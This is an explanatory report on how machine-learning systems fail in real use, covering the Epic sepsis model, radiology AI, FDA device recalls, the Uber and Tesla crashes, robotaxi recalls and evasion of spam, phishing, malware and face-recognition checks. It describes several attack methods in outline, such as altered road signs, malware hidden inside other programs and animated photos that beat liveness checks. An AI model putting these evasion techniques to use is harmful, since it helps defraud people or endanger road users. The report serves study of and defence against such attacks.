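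In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a retrospective test of the Epic sepsis model on their own hospital's patients, comparing scores the model had already given with what later happened. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900, of which only about 840 (12%) involved sepsis.

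The Michigan team also found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed this gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had it, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, and it could score well by raising the alarm just as they did. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had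 already acted. Much of the drop from Epic's figure thus reflects a badly chosen target rather than distribution shift. Epic did develop the model on other hospitals' patients, but this design fault would have been there even with identical patients.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital should do first. The company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection about the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The 183 patients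 are about 7% of those with sepsis, the same figure that the researchers presented as disappointing.

There is separate evidence that distribution shift did matter. A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022 found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. If so, some hospitals had more patients of a kind the model already predicted poorly for, just as Maryland had more cases that were hard for the employment model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the sepsis model's AUC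 across the published tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a replacement for the model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the criticism cannot have been the original reason for the change. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients, which directly addresses distribution shift.

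In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) prospectively tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using scores it produced in live use. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Because Epic had changed the target, the algorithm and the local adjustment together, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from correcting for distribution shift.

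Large differences between hospitals remained even after local adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. Staff who want warning of sepsis within the next 12 hours still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. The test excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan because the patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, and the model gives no reliable score that early.

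As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. But none of these studies measured how many patients were harmed. When the model failed to alert, doctors may still have made the diagnosis, because they were watching the same patients and often began treatment without the model's help.

### Radiology models at new hospitals

Sepsis models are only one kind of medical AI, and Epic's first one may have been unusually weak. Radiology offers a broader sample, because many researchers have tested image-reading models on scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data. This is called external validation. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, gathered 83 such studies, covering 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on the outside data,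 and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

Another systematic review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison between a model's performance where it was developed and its performance elsewhere. Performance was 6% lower elsewhere on average. The drop was 10% or less in 60 of the studies, though results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. A hospital that buys a model can therefore expect a small loss, but it can't rule out a very large one without testing the model locally.

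The causes of these failures can often be identified. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, describes a fracture detector that researchers trained on younger patients and then tried on older ones. Its specificity, the share of patients without fractures it correctly clears, dropped sharply. This is a clear case of distribution shift, because older bones look different from younger ones.

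These reviews could overstate or understate the problem. Yu and colleagues warn that the outside datasets tended to be small and that researchers may not have published all their results. Some of the measured drop may also come from models that had overfitted to their original data, which made their initial accuracy look too high. More importantly, most of the studies used stored images, so they show that accuracy falls at new hospitals but not whether a radiologist would have caught the additional errors.

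### Reports and recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, collects reports of malfunctions and injuries and publishes manufacturers' recalls. These records come from devices in use, so they should be the best place to look for harm from adversarial attacks or distribution shift.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the newest analysis, followed 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The most commonly reported problem among recalled devices was that someone had not used the device as the manufacturer intended. This usage problem affected 12 recalled devices, compared with 11 that had software problems and 10 that gave wrong or unexpected output. Devices with a reported usage problem had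 about 3.3 times the recall rate of otherwise similar devices, though the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a tenfold higher rate.

A usage problem could result from a nurse's mistake or from distribution shift, and the codes do not distinguish the two. Ren and colleagues point out that usage problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike the one it was built for.

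*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counts each pairing of a recall with a device as a separate event, which gives 182 events for 60 of 950 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of them. About 43% of the events came within a year of the device's clearance, and devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. One would expect this pattern if the devices were encountering unfamiliar kinds of patients, but also if they had ordinary bugs.

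The root causes the FDA lists for recalls do not show whether distribution shift or an adversarial attack was responsible. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by the cause on file. Software design accounted for 42%, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. The full list of 42 possible causes includes packaging and storage, but not a change in the patient population or a deliberate attack. A manufacturer who discovered either would probably have to file it under software design or "other".

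Individual reports of malfunctions and injuries are more detailed, and they show how little the totals mean. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a blood-glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 594 of them. Both reports classified as deaths state that the device was unrelated to the death. One user of the glucose monitor got a wrong reading from an expired test strip. In another case, software for analysing heart scans apparently missed a patient's disease, but the company traced the error to one of its human analysts.

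The failures in the microbe reports look more like distribution shift. The machine compares each sample with a library of known profiles, and many misidentifications appear to come from gaps in that library. Even these reports seldom record whether a patient received the wrong treatment.

Reports can also make a device seem at fault when the cause is unknown. In 2021 Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 after it, with at least 10 people injured (republished in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). Two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which owns TruDi, denies any causal link. The number of operations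 isn't public, so some of the increase could reflect wider use. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming.

None of these analyses identifies an attack. They also give no failure rate, because the FDA doesn't record how often clinicians use each device. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, conclude that there is no reliable estimate of the rate of AI-related harm in healthcare. They do describe research that measured a rate in one setting. At 16 clinics in Kenya, reviewers judged that a language model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the patient's notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious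 harm that its investigators attributed to the model. A model that gives harmful advice in 8% of encounters may not make patients measurably worse off if clinicians catch enough of its mistakes.

### Attacks on medical models

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued that attacks on medical models are a cause for concern. Finlayson and other researchers had earlier attacked models that detect eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. When the attacker had full access to the model, changes to the images that a doctor couldn't see reduced its accuracy to about zero.

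The *Science* article is mostly about why someone would want to attack a medical model. American doctors are paid for procedures that insurers approve, and insurers increasingly use software to decide what to approve. A dermatologist could alter a photograph of a harmless mole so that the insurer's model classifies it as cancerous and approves an operation. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in healthcare, but they argued that a cruder version was already common, since some doctors choose billing codes to get the largest payment a claims system will allow. Among other measures, they proposed that imaging devices store a digital fingerprint of each picture when it is taken, so that an investigator could later check whether anyone had changed it.

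This fraud is unlikely to show up in the FDA's records, because a successful attack would appear as an approved claim in an insurer's files, and neither the doctor nor the device manufacturer would have an adverse event to report. The lack of attacks in device reports is therefore good evidence against frequent sabotage that noticeably injures patients, but weak evidence against fraud.

Sabotage of medical scans is at least feasible. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues built software that adds tumours to CT scans or removes them. With a hospital's permission, they planted a small device on its network and intercepted real scans. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in nearly all of the scans with added tumours, and so did a screening model. The attack does not depend on a weakness specific to AI, because the altered scans fool people too.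 Ordinary network security is therefore the most useful defence, and making the model more robust would do little.

### The 2018 Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg in the last seconds before the crash.

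| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detected her, and the system classified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object again and planned to steer around her |
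| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised the danger, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

The sensors worked, detecting Herzberg when the car was still about 110 metres away. A car travelling at 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Distribution shift could explain the classifier's confusion, because people pushing bicycles across dark roads were probably rare in the training data, but the NTSB's conclusions don't depend on this.

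Several design decisions made the confusion fatal. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict where it would go, so it repeatedly treated a person who had been crossing the road steadily for several seconds as a new object with no history. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent emergency braking at false alarms. When the delay ended, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision. In that situation it was designed to warn the operator and slow gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

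Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. This conventional safety feature would very likely have saved her life, regardless of how Uber's software classified her.

The operator had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

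More varied training data might have produced a stable classification, but it would not have changed the rest of this design. Uber had announced in December 2017 that its cars had driven two million miles. One crash is far too little to estimate a death rate, although a death this early looks bad compared with the record of American drivers, who kill about one person per 100 million miles.

### Tesla's Autopilot

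Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay alert. The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in August 2021 after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had examined 956 reported crashes and found that 467 fit three patterns.

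In 211 of the 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. These 211 crashes killed 14 people, and in 59 of them the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In another 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver accidentally turned off Autosteer, the steering function. In the remaining 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on wet pavement.

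NHTSA blamed crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot on a combination of driver inattention and a design that allowed it. Drivers could use Autopilot in many situations it could not reliably handle, and the system checked their attention mainly by measuring force on the steering wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more warnings. NHTSA soon opened a second inquiry into whether the update was enough.

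The investigation focused on why drivers failed to intervene, so it provides less evidence about why the cars hadn't braked. Parked fire engines with flashing lights, often at night, could well be a case of distribution shift. The 145 crashes on slippery roads also happened in unusual conditions, but the cause may have been poor control of the car on a wet surface rather than a perception error.

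In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. These conditions had degraded the camera images themselves, so this investigation concerns natural corruption more directly. More data could fix the problem if Tesla's training set contained too little glare, but not if the cameras could not capture enough detail through it.

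Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a reliable rate for these crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla was automatically notified mostly of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, which make up about 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla publishes the number of miles driven per crash, but drivers use Autopilot largely on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile even without Autopilot.

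### Robotaxi recalls

Robotaxis have no human driver, so their failures are better evidence about the software. When a company corrects a safety defect in its driving software, it files a recall with NHTSA, even though the fix is usually a software download. The filings describe what went wrong in specific situations.

In May 2025, Waymo, the largest US operator, recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It had recorded 16 such collisions since 2022, with no injuries. Distribution shift is a reasonable guess at the cause, because thin chains across a driveway are hard to detect and probably rare in driving data. Some of the collisions may instead have been ordinary errors on familiar objects, since Waymo's vehicles have driven past many gates, and outsiders can't tell without the training data.

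In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because its cars had been driving past school buses stopped with their lights flashing and stop signs out. This is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. These failures are harder to explain by unfamiliarity, since school buses are common and standardised, and the rule is in every driving manual. The fault is more likely in how the software decides what to do around a stopped bus.

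Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, issued two recalls in May 2025. In Las Vegas, one of its cars had wrongly predicted the movement of a car approaching from the side. In San Francisco, an electric scooter rider had run into a Zoox vehicle and fallen, and the vehicle then moved while the rider was on the ground beside it. The second case was a rare situation that the designers had not planned for properly. In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles that sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions or blocked a crossing. It had found 62 instances in a little over three months. Because these errors were so frequent and happened at ordinary junctions, they most likely occurred on familiar data.

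Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The 16 collisions with gates and chains amount to roughly one for every three or four million miles. The faults behind the recalls were real, but by the company's own figures the system is considerably safer than the average driver.

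### Attacks on road signs and lane markings

Researchers have made car software misread the road several times. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A classifier identified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. This is the standard example of an adversarial attack on a car, but the researchers had trained the classifier themselves, and it was not controlling a vehicle.

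Researchers then tested commercial cars. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on a road surface, and a Tesla Model S using Autosteer treated them as a lane marking and steered towards the opposite lane. Tesla replied that the driver could take over at any time. In 2020, the security company McAfee lengthened the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign with a two-inch strip of black tape. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate. The camera's manufacturer, Mobileye, objected that the altered sign could have fooled a person too. Newer Mobileye cameras did not make the mistake.

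In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of road signs and pedestrians instead of using physical objects. They also hid an image of a stop sign in a digital billboard's advertisement for less than half a second, and a Tesla reacted to it as if it were real.

These successes may exaggerate how well attacks work in general, because researchers tend to publish the attacks that worked on the system they chose. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang et al., 2025) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, but they did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers suggested. One reason is that commercial systems often remember a sign once they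 have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the camera continuously from the moment the sign comes into view.

There is no publicly confirmed crash caused by a sticker, sign or projection designed to fool a car's vision system. Vandals routinely deface and steal road signs, but someone who wants to cause a crash has easier methods than an optimised sticker, and most of these also work on human drivers.

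In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco used a cruder attack on automated cars. They found that a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Waymo or Cruise robotaxi would immobilise it until an employee came to help, and they did this around the city to object to the spread of driverless cars. This fits the definition of an adversarial attack, since the protesters chose an input to stop the car. The harm was blocked traffic. Better vision would have helped little, because a car that detects something strange attached to it is probably right not to drive on.

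Some Tesla owners have attacked their own cars in a different way. Autopilot checked for a driver's hands by measuring force on the wheel, so these owners hung a weight there to silence the warnings. One company sold a purpose-made weight, the Autopilot Buddy, until NHTSA ordered it to stop in June 2018. The trick works on a simple sensor and involves no machine learning, but it is still a deliberate false input. If a car with a weight on its wheel crashed and the driver removed the weight afterwards, the log would show a hand on the wheel and no braking, and investigators would reasonably conclude that the driver had been inattentive.

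An attack on a sign could disappear from the records in the same way. If a strip of tape on a speed limit sign made a car accelerate and hit something, the car's log would record only a misread speed limit, and the tape might have fallen off before anyone looked. The number of known attacks is therefore a minimum. But an altered sign stays in place, and every passing car with the same software would tend to misread it. A company with thousands of robotaxis that upload their data would see a cluster of identical errors at one spot. Attacks could go unnoticed if they are isolated or aimed at privately owned cars that report little, but unnoticed attacks are much less likely to be common on streets where robotaxis drive every day.

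## Attacks on malware, spam, fraud and face-recognition systems

Criminals can make money whenever they get past a spam filter, malware detector or identity check, while they have little to gain from a car misreading a sign. Companies that run these filters, detectors and checks therefore face constant attacks. Most known attackers use simple tricks, and there is hardly any evidence of the optimised alterations that researchers study.

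*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of what these attackers do. Academics wrote it with staff from Meta, the security company Norton and the AI-security firm Robust Intelligence. A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would change a model's output. Many laboratory attacks use gradients to find the most damaging change, but an attacker can work by trial and error without them.

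### Spam on Facebook

Spammers on Facebook have to get past four layers of defence. The first three check, in order, whether a script or bot is behind an action, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves abnormally, for example by posting very fast. Only the last layer examines the content of the post, and this is where Facebook uses the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack.

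Facebook's check for automation is designed to stop a common laboratory attack, in which the attacker sends a classifier thousands of slightly different inputs and learns from the answers. A spammer whose post disappears also can't tell which layer of defence caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. Spammers could avoid attention by posting slowly, but each post earns so little that they need to send a great many. Apruzzese and colleagues explain why a sophisticated attack on the classifier is unattractive, but they give no figures for how much spam gets through, so their description doesn't show how well the defences work.

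### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the July 2022 logs of a commercial detector that analyses screenshots of web pages, looking only at the 40 domains that phishers imitated most. The detector had passed human analysts 9,174 pages that it could not classify with confidence. Two of the researchers had to look through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that someone might have altered to evade the detector.

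The other 4,500 or so were out of distribution, meaning they differed greatly from anything in the training data. Some showed a company's new logo or one of the changing backgrounds typical of Netflix. Among the pages this detector found difficult, cases of distribution shift outnumbered possible attacks by about 45 to 1. This ratio counts difficult pages rather than harm, and analysts had a chance to correct the detector's mistakes on all of them.

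Phishers used simple methods to alter the 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. The counts for all methods add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

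A phishing page also has to fool a person, which limits how far a phisher can distort it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, studied how 470 people perceived altered pages, including real ones that had got past a commercial detector. In similar experiments, some altered pages tricked most participants, even IT experts, while most users easily recognised others. *SpacePhish* tested attacks that require few enough resources to appeal to real phishers. These attacks reduced the performance of many detectors by only 3% to 10%, and some detectors were immune.

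### Two evasion contests

In a 2021 contest, competitors had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. A page evaded a detector if it received less than a 10% probability of being phishing. The organisers chose web pages because they are easier to modify than malware, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). Four teams achieved a perfect score within the contest's 42 days, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they sent to the detectors.

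Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky won with 320 queries, and the runners-up needed 343. One person came third with 608, and the fourth team used 9,982. Research papers often use the number of queries to measure what an attack requires, but this count doesn't include time or human effort. The winners finished on the last day, while the person in third place finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its attack and may have spent the least human effort of all. The winners and the third-placed competitor both relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

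Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2020 malware contest in which some competitors built detectors and others tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The best detector, which included a layer designed to notice an attacker who kept testing it, stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program, a simple and well-known technique.

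### Whether attackers compute gradients

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the evidence can support. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove it (yet)." A blurred logo looks much the same whether a person or an algorithm chose the blur, so only the phisher could confirm which it was. The team also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients, but victims would rarely know how an attacker had designed the input.

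The economic argument is stronger. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made it in a Twitter discussion in July 2022. Berlin argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, rather than optimising the input. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. The researcher Battista Biggio replied that such attacks still show which designs are insecure. AI coding tools have since made this kind of engineering much cheaper, so Berlin's argument is probably weaker now than in 2022.

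Gradients may also matter less than the debate suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a commercially used detector with an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. The researchers accept that real attackers might not use gradients, but assume they could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. In the paper's attack, trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the parts that mattered. If gradients mainly reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs, it is more useful to ask how many guesses the defender allows.

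Few adversarial attacks are practical against network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of a break-in in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider normally can't see the model or send it test queries. The detector's measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, especially for detectors whose models keep changing. Both papers cite work by Apruzzese for the absence of known cases. They add technical reasons to expect few such attacks, but no new observations of attackers.

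### What security researchers test

Academic research mostly concerns other systems. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a system in real use.

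About 72% of the 88 papers focused on attacks and 28% on defences. 89% considered only deep learning, although companies often use simpler models. Just over a quarter didn't mention costs. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those included the attacker's working time, which the 2021 contest suggests can be the largest expense. Apruzzese and colleagues think the field as a whole has concentrated too much on images and isolated models, while criminals attack whole systems that often process other kinds of data. They don't consider the individual papers wrong.

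### The cases in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies are the usual evidence that such attacks happen outside the laboratory. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examined eight cases, most from ATLAS and the rest from well-known papers. It asked whether anyone had acted maliciously and whether the attacker or the defender had an easier option.

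| Case | Who was behind it | Easier option or simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Security researchers, who disclosed the flaw | Little besides a more robust model |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers, who disclosed the flaw | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Leak of Clearview AI's face-recognition code and data | A third party disclosed it, with no confirmed attack on the model | Basic server security |
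| Copying a translation model | Academics | Building a translation service from scratch |
| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academics | Cropping out the patch, which also draws attention to the wearer |
| Sound that defeats voice verification | Academics | Accepting only registered devices |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's results | A commercial rival, which denied it | No remedy needed |
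| Chinese tax-invoice fraud | Criminals | Fingerprints or registration in person |

Only one of the eight cases, the tax fraud, was clearly a crime. However, Raff and colleagues excluded cases in which people found the weakness entirely by hand, such as when Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Real attackers seem to do much of their work by hand, so this rule may have removed many of the malicious cases. One in eight is therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks on AI are malicious.

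Their argument that attackers have easier options is more convincing. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can change the patient's record instead of subtly altering a scan. A malware author can buy or download a "packer", a tool that disguises a program's contents, without needing to study the detector. Raff and colleagues conclude that a robust model is most useful after a data theft has exposed it, and when customers run it on their own computers, where attackers can take it apart.

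### The Cylance bypass

Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning to decide whether a file was malicious. Such detectors sometimes block legitimate programs, so Cylance had added a whitelist, which made the software more lenient towards files that resembled certain trusted ones. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they had examined the product and worked out what was on the whitelist. When they added text from the whitelist to malicious files, the detector classified the files as harmless.

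The attack didn't need gradients, and the change didn't have to be invisible, because nobody looks at the text inside a program before running it. It was a new version of an old trick against spam filters, in which spammers add innocent words to a message to outweigh the suspicious ones. The weakness came from a whitelist that was meant to prevent errors on ordinary files but also showed attackers what to imitate.

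Raff and colleagues think Cylance did need a more robust model, and they report that one became part of its remedy. Home users could buy the product, so anyone could study a copy and test files on it in private. An antivirus company can't see tests run on an attacker's own computer, whereas Facebook can watch for a spammer who keeps probing its filter. Ashkenazy and Zini showed that criminals could have used the method, but there is no confirmed case of anyone doing so.

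### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

From 2018, two people in Shanghai, surnamed Wu and Zhou, used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices. The government platform verified users' faces and asked them to move to prove that a live person was in front of the camera. The pair bought photographs and identity data on the black market and animated the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. They then sent the platform the animation instead of a live picture from the phone's camera.

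Accounts of the case give almost the same sum but differ on what the money was. MITRE (2023) describes "losses of over $77 million", and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists that amount as money the pair collected. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that they allegedly netted 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* instead gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices.

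The newspaper's version is more plausible. A company that buys a fake invoice can claim an expense it never had, so the state loses the tax on that expense rather than the whole amount. At China's standard company tax rate of 25%, false expenses of 500 million yuan would cost the state 125 million yuan, or about $19 million. The sellers would probably have earned even less, because nobody would pay more for a fake invoice than it saves in tax. The true loss may have been far below the figure in the catalogues, though probably still in the millions of dollars.

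A Shanghai newspaper report by Yuan (2021) describes what appears to be the same case, as presented by prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district. The court convicted those involved of infringing citizens' personal information. They had also used the method to help other people get past face checks in payment, security and government apps, so the invoices may be only part of the harm.

The fraud counts as an adversarial attack because the pair chose the input to make the system err. The check for a live person failed, but the face matcher seems to have worked correctly, since the faces belonged to the people whose identities the pair had bought. Training the matcher to withstand small changes in pixels would therefore not have helped, though registration in person might have prevented the fraud.

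Other attacks on face recognition have been just as practical. The Black Hat conference presentation *The Living Dead* (2023) mentions two young men who opened 76 fake accounts at a bank in 2019. It also reports that criminals sold identity documents with good photographs for about $5 a set. The OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (December 2025) records that local government employees in Wenzhou wore printed masks of their colleagues' faces to clock in for them, which led to some unearned pay at most.

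Face-swapping software has made more convincing attacks easier. An ATLAS case from late 2025 describes how attackers could use such software to pass a remote identity check, such as a bank performs when a customer opens an account by phone. Mitchell (2025) explains in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that the scenario came from iProov, a biometrics company whose own staff had carried it out in a test environment, so the case doesn't establish that anyone suffered a loss. The earlier frauds make the method a credible threat, although iProov has a commercial interest in publicising it.

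### Drift that attackers cause

As with spam filters, a fall in a phishing detector's accuracy doesn't show what caused it. The detector may miss pages because a bank has redesigned its logo and phishers have copied the new one, or because phishers have distorted the old logo to avoid detection. A good deal of the "drift" measured in spam or malware data may therefore be deliberate evasion.

Retraining can address both adversarial attacks and distribution shift. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sends difficult pages to analysts and learns from their answers. Nobody has to work out why a page was difficult before adding it to the training data.

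Retraining also limits how long an attack works. Raff and colleagues say regular updates create concept drift for the attacker, who has to find a new method when the model changes. If a company retrains every 90 days and each update defeats the current trick, a trick discovered at a random time will last 45 days on average. With weekly retraining, it will last three or four days on average, and the contestant who needed 12 days to beat seven phishing detectors would have faced at least one new set of models before finishing.

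When a bank changes its logo, one round of new data can fix the problem for as long as the bank keeps that logo, which may be years. Phishers, however, can start looking for another trick the day the model is updated. A security company therefore has to keep paying for new labels, even if its customers and their ordinary data never change. Retraining also gives attackers a chance to contaminate the training data. Raff and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely for an average company and suggest digitally signing each labelled example so that the company can detect later tampering.

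### Attacks that nobody notices

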